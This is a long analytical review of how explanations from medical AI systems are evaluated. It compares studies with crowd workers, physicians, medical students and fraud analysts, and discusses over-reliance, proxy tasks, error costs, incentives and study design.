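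Accuracy is also a poor measure of over-reliance in this task. A layperson choosing between nevus and melanoma who answers wrongly after a wrong prediction has given the same answer as the AI, but a physician could have given any of hundreds of wrong diagnoses. Suppose the picture shows Lyme disease, and a physician first writes "ringworm" but switches to "pityriasis rosea" after the AI predicts it. The physician has followed a wrong prediction, but their accuracy has not changed. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, which the typed answers should make possible.

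The format also let physicians keep their own diagnosis in first place and put the AI's second, whereas laypeople had to choose one. This may be why the physicians' gain was twice as large for the three answers together as for the first answer.

Judged by their first answers, the physicians under-relied heavily on the AI and rejected much good advice. Their first answers were correct 33% of the time, while the AI was correct 79% of the time. If the AI's wrong predictions did not affect the physicians' accuracy, its correct ones must have raised it by about 27 points, to roughly 40%. So in most cases where the AI was right, the physicians did not put the correct diagnosis first. They did, however, include the correct diagnosis among their three answers about 70% of the time.

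None of this shows that physicians were easily misled. In the X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues, doctors rated models lower for misplaced heat maps, while computer science students who saw the same images did not. This is better evidence that doctors check explanations, although it concerns their ratings of models rather than their diagnoses. Xu and colleagues note that earlier studies outside dermatology found that AI had misled medical experts.

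### Did the order of the explanations change?

A developer who relied on the lay results would choose text, which ranked last among physicians. The table shows the physicians' gains over their unaided answers, in percentage points, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Display | First diagnosis correct | Any of three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
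| Similar cases | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

For the first diagnosis, this order is almost exactly the reverse of the laypeople's. The argument for testing with clinicians depends on reversals like this, so it matters how reliable this one is.

The evidence that clinicians did worse with text explanations than with the prediction alone is not very strong. The 8.1-point difference was not significant (the preprint gives P = .268 in the main text and P = .205 in a supplementary table), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. With results this variable, a study would need about five times as many physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction, but they did best with heat maps when all three of their answers are counted.

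Showing a reversal requires testing whether the effect of text differs between the groups, not just whether it is significant in either one. Text was 2.9 points better than the prediction alone for laypeople and 8.1 points worse for physicians, a difference of 11 points. Combining the standard errors of the two estimates gives a P value of roughly .10 for this difference. That is suggestive, but the calculation doesn't account for the groups' different tasks, and the difference between nevus and melanoma may be easier to put into words than the difference between pityriasis rosea and atopic dermatitis.

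The prompts also differed between the two groups. For physicians, the researchers asked GPT-4V to address a general medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology. That prompt did not mention the ABCDE rule, and it described every picture as an inflammatory disease, although cutaneous T-cell lymphoma is a cancer. Physicians may have read worse text than laypeople did, and may also have read it more critically.

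If text did hold physicians back, it was probably by making them reject correct predictions. Physicians with text gained 10 points less than those with the prediction alone when the AI was right (P = .11), and did 3 points better when it was wrong (P = .65). A physician who sees a weak reason beside a correct diagnosis may dismiss both. Explanations can help clinicians, though. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists improved from 79.9% to 82.7% when the AI added explanations to its predictions.

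The clearest reversal between laypeople and physicians was in how well their confidence matched their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Laypeople with text did worse on this measure than laypeople with other displays (P < .001), while physicians with text did better than physicians with other displays (P = .01). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder. That may be right, but physicians gave so few correct answers when the AI was wrong that a handful of those answers could have produced the correlation between confidence and accuracy.

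AI help also improved both groups' accuracy, and neither group's final accuracy differed significantly between displays. Without AI, both groups were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With AI, this gap narrowed from about 3 points to under 2 for laypeople and from about 5 points to 3 for physicians. The researchers had trained their models to perform evenly across skin tones. Models without this training had wider gaps, but no participants used them, so the experiment cannot show how much the training helped to narrow the participants' gap.

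### Medical students on the physicians' task

The researchers added the medical students because the lay and physician tasks were not comparable. Students and physicians judged the same kinds of pictures in the same format, with explanations from the same prompt, so any difference between the two groups can't come from the task or the wording of the prompt.

Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right on a picture that the AI got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (P = .04), after adjustment for factors such as age and experience. It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (P = .005).

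The "deferential" label is unreliable because it rests on about two wrong predictions per person. A layperson who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance of missing both pictures (0.3 × 0.3), so about one such person in eleven would be labeled deferential. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing both (0.885 × 0.885), so most such physicians would be labeled deferential.

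People who know less will be classed as deferential more often, even if they rely on the AI no more than others do. This could explain at least part of the difference between students and physicians. It also weakens another of the study's findings, that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's output (among laypeople, 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest). Zewe reports this gap as a sign that the people who need help most are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the study's definition of deference would produce some of the gap by itself.

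The regression only partly supports Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years (P = .02), but those with five to ten years or more than 20 did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. The score on a short reasoning test was a stronger predictor (P < .001). The test consisted of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and people who resist those answers may also be more willing to question an AI.

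The student comparison also leaves out laypeople, who never attempted the physicians' task, so at best it shows a difference between more and less experienced people within medicine. The simplest remedy would be to give physicians the melanoma task. They would probably be accurate enough without the AI that its wrong predictions would visibly lower their accuracy, and since there are only two possible answers, every error after a wrong prediction would count as following the AI.

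### Seeing the AI's answer first

The results are weaker than the "clear evidence" Xu and colleagues claim for their recommendation that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first order, but the difference was not significant for any display. Among physicians with text, it was 19 points higher before adjustment and 12 points after (P = .15). The "deferential" label is less of a problem in this comparison, because the researchers assigned the order at random and skill should be about equal in both groups. But with about 19 physicians in each order, one person changes the share by about five points.

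The order also had no significant effect on final accuracy for laypeople (P = .65) or physicians (P = .57). Diagnosing first may still be sensible. It takes only a little time and leaves a record of what the clinician thought, and a real anchoring effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. But Columbia DBMI is wrong to describe the effect among physicians as an established finding.

### The same explanations for the public and medical students

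In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) gave both groups identical materials, which avoided the problem of different tasks. They used QCancer, a statistical tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms. Participants read descriptions of invented patients, each with an estimated risk of stomach or esophageal cancer and an explanation of the estimate. The final samples were 94 people from Prolific and 69 medical students at British universities.

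The researchers compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Both start from a healthy 40-year-old who doesn't smoke and has no symptoms. Occlusion-1 replaces one of the patient's features with the healthy value, leaves the others alone and records how far the predicted risk falls:

contribution of a feature = risk for the patient − risk with that feature set to its healthy value

One of the invented patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite. QCancer estimates her risk at 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, it would be 1.1%, so Occlusion-1 gives that symptom 30.8 points. Her age gets 28.7 points, indigestion 22.1, smoking 17.7 and loss of appetite 11.3, while her weight lowers the total by 2.2. These add up to 108 points, more than three times her estimated risk. The features reinforce one another, so removing any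 one of them removes much of the same risk, and Occlusion-1 counts that shared risk each time. SHAP avoids this by dividing the shared risk among the features, but the meaning of each number is harder to put into words.

Each participant saw SHAP charts for two patients and Occlusion-1 explanations for two others. Half the participants saw the Occlusion-1 explanations as charts, and the other half saw them as short lists of sentences. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, from 0 to 10.

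| Explanation | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 | 4.82 | see below |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 | 5.06 | 6.03 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 | 5.41 | 5.66 |

(For the missing entry the paper prints 6.73, but it also describes this score as the lowest of the three, so the number is probably a misprint.)

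When the researchers combined Occlusion-1's two formats, both groups said they understood it better than SHAP and trusted it more. The groups may have differed over the format, but the evidence for this is again incomplete. Members of the public felt they understood the text better than either chart. Students rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text about equally for understanding, and they trusted only the chart significantly more than SHAP. The public rated the Occlusion-1 text 1.06 points higher than the chart, while students rated it 0.09 points lower. Combining the standard errors gives a P value of about .07 for this difference between the groups.

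A separate test found that participants could feel able to understand an explanation without understanding it. The researchers asked them to choose the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Members of the public did not reliably beat that rate with either method. Students did so only with Occlusion-1, with an estimated success rate of about 39%, which was not significantly better than their rate with SHAP. Most participants in both groups could find the largest number and so name the feature that mattered most, but most did not know what the number measured.

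The disagreement between the groups would have mattered little to a developer. A test on Prolific would have favored text, which the students found about as clear as the chart. In the dermatology results, by contrast, physicians ranked the laypeople's first choice last. Rago and colleagues did not ask anyone to diagnose or refer a patient, and had no prediction-only arm, so they could not test whether the explanations improved decisions. They cite a study of intensive care doctors by Nagendran and colleagues, in which the doctors' self-reported understanding of an explanation did not correlate with its influence on their behavior.

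They also had no text version of SHAP, because they could not express it in sentences that were both faithful and readable. The public's preference for text over SHAP charts could therefore reflect the format, the method or both. Their students were 22 on average and had little clinical experience, so a practicing doctor who reads risk estimates every week might respond differently.

### Physicians and people standing in for patients

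*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a science news article from November, describes an experiment in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes or mechanisms. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This could be because a counterfactual can tell patients what they might change, which is less useful to a physician choosing between diagnoses. A tool for both groups might need two kinds of explanation, but satisfaction alone does not establish which kind would lead either group to better decisions.

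## How simplified tasks, measures and incentives distort crowd results

Crowd workers can't do most diagnostic tasks, so a researcher who uses them in place of doctors usually gives them an easier task and picks cases to suit it. Pay is usually a few dollars. If the workers' results differ from those doctors would have produced, the task, the cases or the pay could be the cause, as could the workers' lack of medical knowledge.

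### Guessing the AI's answer or making the decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) changed the task but kept the same kind of participant. They recruited adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was right on 18 of the 24 plates.

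Every participant who received explanations saw two kinds, one for each half of the photographs. The first showed four example plates that the AI treated as similar, and the second listed the ingredients it had recognized. Either could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a user could discover by comparing the plate with the examples. In another, the list named avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

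In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task in which they saw the true fat content and the explanation, then guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 worked without the AI.

| | Guessing the AI's answer: examples | Guessing: ingredients | Deciding for oneself: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
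|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI or its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who did the proxy task, guessing the AI's answer, preferred the examples, while people who made the decision themselves preferred the ingredients. The proxy task also didn't reveal that the two explanations differed in safety. People guessed equally well with both, but those who made the decision overcame far more of the AI's errors with the examples (P = .01).

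A developer who relied on people's preferences in the proxy task would have chosen the examples, which happened to be the safer explanation. Using preferences from the more realistic experiment, the same developer would have chosen the ingredients, which led to more over-reliance. Making the task realistic therefore does not help much if the researcher still measures preference instead of over-reliance.

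Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. When the AI was right, participants were correct 78% of the time with examples and 81% with ingredients, a difference that was not significant. With an AI that is right on three-quarters of the plates, these figures give averages of about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredients. If the differences were real and stayed the same, the average would be higher with ingredients whenever the AI's accuracy was above 83%, or 15/(15 + 3).

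The reversal reflects the tasks and measures rather than medical expertise, since all these participants were laypeople. The same thing could happen in a study that asked radiologists to guess an AI's output. The participants in the second experiment were even roughly the right users for an app that helps the public choose meals.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but they can finish the real task by simply accepting its recommendation. In the proxy task, 61% of participants said the ingredients required more thinking. People making the decision may have avoided that work and trusted the AI instead. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure effort in the second experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Only the first group knew the true fat content, and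 the first group earned $2 for about seven minutes while the second earned $5 for about ten. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

A smaller third study suggests that asking people to think aloud, a standard research method, can change what they do. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task this way, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. If the true share were 37%, as in the second experiment, eight or more out of 11 would prefer the examples only about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking made participants study the explanations more closely. Graduate students may also have different preferences from Mechanical Turk workers. But researchers use the same method with clinicians, and a doctor who has to comment on every heat map will probably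 look at it more closely than one working through a list of patients.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes another experiment with stand-in participants in which preference was a misleading measure of usefulness. Participants did a simplified version of matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlighting helped them, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score.

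Studies with clinicians have a similar weakness. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Heat maps and other methods that mark important inputs often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI but had a less clear effect on their decisions.

### Three fraud analysts, two conclusions

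Even testing experts on their own job may not give reliable results. Two experiments outside medicine tested the same explanation methods with the same three professional fraud analysts, but the researchers reached different conclusions.

The analysts review purchases for an online retailer. A model scores each purchase's fraud risk, and the system automatically approves the safest purchases and blocks the most suspicious. The analysts decide the rest, using details such as addresses, the customer's history and the type of device. In both experiments, the explanation was a list of the six features that most affected the risk score, colored green if they lowered it and red if they raised it. The researchers produced these lists with LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

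*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used real purchases and the retailer's own model, but the purchases were selected so that half were fraudulent. Analysts who saw only the purchase details were right 62% of the time. When they also saw the model's risk score, their accuracy fell to 51%, about chance. Adding explanations raised it to between 57% and 60%. A retailer that already showed its analysts the score might have concluded that it should add explanations.

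In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues brought the analysts back and made the experiment more like their job. Fraud now made up 15% of the purchases, the true rate, and analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers increased the sample to 500 purchases per condition and measured how much revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions.

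The researchers also added two sham explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address. If analysts do equally well with a sham, any benefit from the real explanation does not come from its content.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
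| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful. None of the real explanations reduced losses compared with the score alone, and the random features did at least as well as any of them. Analysts also took longer with explanations than with the score alone.

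The results in the table also depend on the measure. Analysts were most accurate with LIME, but LIME also led to the largest losses. Approving every purchase would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would have caught no fraud.

The share of fraudulent cases can change the ranking too. If p is the share of fraud, then:

accuracy = p × (share of fraud caught) + (1 − p) × (share of honest purchases approved)

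With the score alone, analysts caught 49.3% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 12% of honest purchases. With LIME, they caught 38.7% and wrongly flagged 8%. At the true fraud rate of 15%, accuracy is higher with LIME because most purchases are honest. If half the purchases were fraudulent and the analysts behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 69% with the score alone and 65% with LIME.

The contrast between the two experiments is less sharp than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They say the earlier study attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed several things at once, so no one can tell which change removed the apparent benefit. Both experiments depended on the same three people, who saw the purchase details alone first, then the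 score, then the explanations, so some of the time they saved once they had the score may have come from practice.

The first experiment had real users, real data and a model already in use, but its results still poorly reflected what the explanations were worth to the retailer. A hospital could make the same mistake by showing radiologists a set of scans in which half the patients have cancer and counting their correct answers.

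### Counting the cost of an error

Amarasinghe and colleagues' measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what the retailer would earn if every decision were correct.

Suppose an honest customer tries to spend v dollars. If the analyst approves the purchase, the retailer earns v now and expects further purchases worth λv. If the analyst blocks it, the customer may pay another way or give up. With β as the probability of losing the sale and δ as the probability of losing the customer's later purchases, the expected loss is (β + δλ)v. A missed fraud costs αv, which includes the refund, the lost goods, card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. Then:

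percent dollar regret = (losses from blocked honest purchases + losses from missed fraud) / (revenue if every decision were correct)

In the paper's 2022 preprint, a missed fraud costs 3v and a wrongly blocked purchase costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3)v, or 0.8v, where v is the value of the purchase. A missed fraud therefore costs almost four times as much as wrongly blocking a purchase of the same value, and either error costs ten times as much on a $1,000 purchase as on a $100 one.

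The measure penalizes approving every purchase. Out of 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 are fraudulent, and approving those costs the retailer 15 × $300, or $4,500. The 85 honest purchases could bring in 85 × $400, or $34,000. The regret is $4,500 / $34,000, or 13%, which is higher than in any of the experiment's conditions, even though 85% of the decisions are correct.

A clinical equivalent would replace the value of the purchase with the harm to the patient. Missing a melanoma would count for more than missing a skin cancer that grows slowly and rarely spreads. The harm from a false alarm would include a biopsy, a scar and weeks of worry. Passing a case to a senior colleague corresponds to a referral or a second reading. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst was always right and that only time was lost. That would be too optimistic in medicine, because specialists also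 make mistakes and a delay can harm the patient.

A hypothetical example shows how the share of sick patients and the seriousness of errors interact. Suppose doctors using only the AI's prediction detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients. Adding an explanation makes them more suspicious, so they detect 90% of cancers but correctly clear 85% of healthy patients.

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
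|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if 50% of patients have cancer | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy if 1% have cancer | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| Missed cancers per 1,000 patients, if 1% have cancer | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms per 1,000 patients, if 1% have cancer | 99 | 149 |

Judged by accuracy, the explanation looks better in a study where half the patients are sick and worse in a clinic where one in a hundred is. Accuracy is the wrong basis for the choice in either setting. In the clinic, the explanation prevents one missed cancer for about every 50 false alarms it adds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what follows an alarm.

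A retailer can estimate its costs in dollars, but doctors and patients may disagree about how many needless biopsies one early diagnosis is worth. Researchers can report missed cases and false alarms separately, then calculate the total harm using a range of weights for the two errors. If one explanation leads to the least harm at every weight in that range, the disagreement doesn't affect which explanation is best.

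At 1% prevalence, a doctor would have to read 1,000 scans to see ten cancers, so experiments with clinicians use samples with an artificially high share of sick patients almost as often as experiments with crowd workers do. Researchers can recalculate the results for the true share afterwards, as in the table. But this assumes that people would behave the same way at that share, which may be wrong because a doctor who has found cancer in every second scan may start to expect it.

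### Counterfactual chest X-rays

A diagnostic experiment can combine several of these simplifications. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to explain a classifier that labels chest X-rays as healthy or showing pneumonia. Each explanation is a counterfactual, a copy of the patient's X-ray altered so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. If the classifier predicts pneumonia for the original, the copy shows the same chest with clearer lungs.

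The method trains one network to turn healthy X-rays into ones with pneumonia and another to do the reverse. Two more networks learn to tell the altered images from real ones, which pushes the first two to make realistic changes. Converting an X-ray and then converting it back must produce something close to the original, so the networks learn to leave the ribs and heart unchanged. Mertes and colleagues added a penalty for altered images that don't change the classifier's answer, which raised the share that do from 38% to 95%.

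The participants were 118 people from the online platform Clickworker, eight of whom reported health care experience. Each saw one kind of explanation for 12 X-rays. One group saw counterfactuals, a second saw image regions selected by LIME, and a third saw heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the classifier's score back through the network to the pixels. Participants moved a slider to blend the explanation into the original image. They gave their own diagnosis, guessed the AI's, and then learned what the AI had decided.

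The counterfactual group guessed the AI's answers much more accurately than either of the other groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanations and more often understood that the AI's answers depended on cloudy areas in the lungs. People with heat maps tended to name parts of the body instead, such as the abdomen or armpits. Participants trusted the AI more with counterfactuals than with relevance heat maps, but not significantly more than with LIME.

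Mertes and colleagues designed the method for people without medical training, particularly patients, as they state in their title. Crowd workers were therefore reasonable participants. But patients don't normally need to guess an AI's output, because someone tells them what it is. The experiment doesn't show whether counterfactuals would help even the method's intended users question a wrong diagnosis or make a better decision about treatment.

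The guessing task also gave counterfactuals an advantage they would not have in a clinic. If the slider clears the lungs, the AI must have predicted pneumonia, and if it clouds them, healthy lungs. Participants who had learned this could answer correctly without understanding anything else about the classifier. The heat maps and LIME regions showed only where the evidence for the prediction was, because Mertes and colleagues had removed the markings for evidence against it. A radiologist would see the AI's answer on the screen anyway, so an explanation would gain nothing by revealing it. The participants' descriptions of what the AI relied on are better evidence of understanding, because the slider alone did not supply those descriptions.

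Radiologists might even do worse than crowd workers at guessing the AI's answers. The AI was wrong on six of the 12 X-rays, although it was right on 91.7% of the images in its ordinary test. A radiologist who diagnosed all 12 correctly and expected a good AI to agree would guess only six of its answers. Participants needed at least eight to earn a bonus, so they had to predict some of the AI's mistakes.

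The classifier's task was simpler than a radiologist's. Mertes and colleagues left out abnormal X-rays without cloudy lungs and labeled all the cloudy ones pneumonia. But a tumor or fluid from heart failure can also make part of a lung look cloudy. A radiologist needs to tell these apart from pneumonia, and a counterfactual that removes the cloudiness does not help with that. The method also exaggerates its changes, because the researchers trained it to produce images that the classifier would label with near certainty. They think this suits beginners but might not suit experts, for whom they suggest smaller changes.

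The experiment shows that people can tell from a counterfactual which visual property a classifier depends on. Radiologists presumably could too, but testing whether this would help them catch the AI's errors requires a different experiment.

In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists looked at 240 predictions, each once with conventional heat maps and once with an animated counterfactual made by another method. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI was right. Counterfactuals raised their confidence in correct findings of disease but had no significant effect on their confidence in false alarms. This is encouraging, because a merely persuasive explanation should raise confidence in both. But two radiologists are too few to represent the profession, and the study measured their confidence in the AI, not their diagnoses. The nonsignificant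 result also does not rule out some increase in confidence in false alarms.

### Pay and attention

A crowd worker on a fixed fee earns the most per hour by finishing quickly, and the quickest way is often to accept the AI's answer. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described how the payment was made up, 41 mentioned a basic fee but no bonus. Most did not explain how the amount was set. Kaur and colleagues warn that in experiments about serious decisions, participants may be motivated mainly by money rather than by the stakes they are supposed to imagine.

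In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they would gain from a correct answer. If so, over-reliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier, or when people are rewarded for correct answers. Participants recruited through Prolific looked for the one true exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In most of the experiments, they received $4 for 20 minutes, whatever their answers. When the researchers added a bonus for correct answers, over-reliance fell.

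Low stakes probably do the most harm to explanations that take effort to use, so a crowd study may not identify the best explanation. In the food experiment, people overlooked more errors with the ingredient lists than with the examples, and others had found the lists more demanding. If a patient's health or a larger bonus had been at stake, people might have read the lists properly and done as well as with the examples. No experiment described here tests whether higher stakes would change the ranking of explanations.

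*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites evidence that bonuses do not always improve performance, and that their effect on effort depends on how interesting people find the task. Participants also learn from a bonus which errors matter. If a researcher pays the same amount for every correct answer, participants lose no more by missing a cancer than by raising a false alarm. Paying more for detecting a cancer would bring the incentive closer to a doctor's, but a small payment will not make participants feel responsible for a patient.

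Researchers also remove participants who don't seem to be paying attention. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 28 of 313 people because of their answers to simple questions such as what color the sky is. It is hard to object to this, since it removes people who answer at random. Mertes and colleagues went further and ignored every guess for which the participant had not moved the slider, so their results apply only to people who look at the explanation. A hospital needs to know what happens when it offers explanations to all its doctors, including those who never open them. An excellent but tedious explanation could do well in an analysis like Mertes and colleagues' and make no difference in the hospital.

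Clinicians in online studies may also work at home for a flat fee and want to finish quickly. Professional pride or interest in the subject may make them try harder than crowd workers, but researchers shouldn't assume this. With either group, the analysis should include everyone assigned to see the explanation.

### What the clinic adds

An online study removes several pressures that affect how doctors use AI, even when the participants are doctors. In practice, a doctor may have to answer for a missed cancer in court or before a medical board. This could make them check the AI more carefully, or follow it because overriding it would be hard to defend. A crowd worker risks losing at most a bonus. A radiologist in an online study has no more liability than the crowd worker, though years of practice may have left them with cautious habits.

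Time pressure is also hard to reproduce. The fraud analysts used their normal kind of interface and reviewed real purchases, yet in interviews reported in the 2022 preprint they called the experiment less stressful than live work. Some had checked the explanations more than they might on the job. Doctors in a quiet online session could easily do the same, and the study would then overstate how much explanations affect them. Researchers can limit the time for each picture, but that does not reproduce ten hours on a ward or an interruption halfway through a scan.

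Leaving out the patient's history probably distorts studies with clinicians more than studies with laypeople. Doctors can use details such as a three-day fever or a drug that suppresses the immune system to contradict the AI, while laypeople can make little use of them. Without the history, doctors depend more on the picture and the AI's output, as did the physicians in the dermatology experiment of Xu and colleagues. An explanation may then seem to add information that doctors would normally have got from the patient. Doctors also have fewer ways to notice that the AI is wrong, so the study could exaggerate both the benefit of a good explanation and the harm of a bad one.

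Researchers can restore the patient's history in an online experiment by adding a short case description to each picture. Liability and the pressure of a full working day are much harder to reproduce there, so researchers have to observe clinicians at work with real patients to study them.

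## What explanations do to clinicians' diagnostic decisions

When doctors perform better with an AI that displays heat maps, its predictions alone may account for the whole gain. Separating the effect of the heat maps from that of the predictions requires a comparison group that sees only the predictions, but summaries of the evidence do not always require studies to include one.

### The prediction helps more than the heat map

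Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 34 directly measured how AI with explanations affected clinicians' decisions. The reviewers classed the effect as positive in 23 studies, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one. But they accepted either AI without explanations or no AI at all as the baseline, so a study could count as positive because the AI's predictions helped, even if the explanations did not.

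One of the 23 positive studies involved 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI's predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the predictions. The further rise to 88.5% with heat maps was not significant, and practice could explain it, because the heat maps always came last.

With 35 surgeons each reading 25 scans, a gain of 0.8 percentage points in accuracy is about seven more correct readings out of 875. When the heat maps led surgeons to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time. If every wrong change replaced a correct reading and every other change corrected a mistake, the surgeons changed only about 18 readings, or 2%, and the heat maps would have had little effect in either direction.

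Few of the 51 studies can support firm conclusions, because only eight had a low risk of bias. Ud Din and colleagues scored each study on five criteria for its type of design, then marked it down if the sample was small. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design, and the median study had ten clinicians.

One of those eight, the experiment with counterfactual chest X-rays, tested 118 people from an online platform instead of clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that these people were not experts, yet they call the experiment the most rigorous in their review and the strongest evidence for explanations based on examples. They also emphasize two other experiments. In one, with 16 participants, clinicians who saw similar cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, with 10 participants, clinicians did better when the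 system gave evidence both for and against a diagnosis. These results are promising, but the claim that examples help clinicians more than heat maps do still depends partly on a crowd study.

For the seven remaining low-risk studies, the review mostly reports clinicians' opinions or their understanding of the output. It gives diagnostic results for three, including the neurosurgeon study. In another of the three, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed help: a confidence score, a marked tumor location, and a marked location with its own confidence score. More detail made the output harder to understand, did not change trust, and lowered accuracy compared with the confidence score alone.

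The third study tested an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps in an emergency department, where 45 physicians used it while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. We can learn little from this about heat maps specifically, since the predictions had no effect either. But it does show that a good result in a reader study may not carry over to a working hospital, where doctors can ignore the whole system.

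### Two melanoma experiments

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 dermatology clinicians diagnosed moles from photographs without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and outlined them on the photograph. Two dermatologists advised on the display. Almost all participants saw the same 15 photographs each time, at least two weeks apart, without being told they were repeats.

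The same research group later ran the eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which each dermatologist judged 16 pictures with predictions alone and then again with explanations. The table gives the averages from both experiments beside those from the neurosurgeons.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Alone | Prediction only | Explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
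| Brain MRI | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | 76 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Explanations added a nonsignificant 0.9 points in the 2024 experiment (P = .34) and a significant 2.8 points in the 2025 experiment (P = .013). The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. In the later study, the classifier was more accurate, participants saw only the explanation it was most confident about, and they did not have to rate their trust after every picture. Any of these could matter, but the difference may also be due to chance. The two gains differ by about 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 estimated from the P values, which gives a P value of roughly .19.

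In both experiments, participants also saw the explanations last, on pictures they had already judged. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, which makes it less likely that participants recalled individual moles, but they could still have improved with practice. Randomly assigning half the dermatologists to see the explanations first would have solved this problem.

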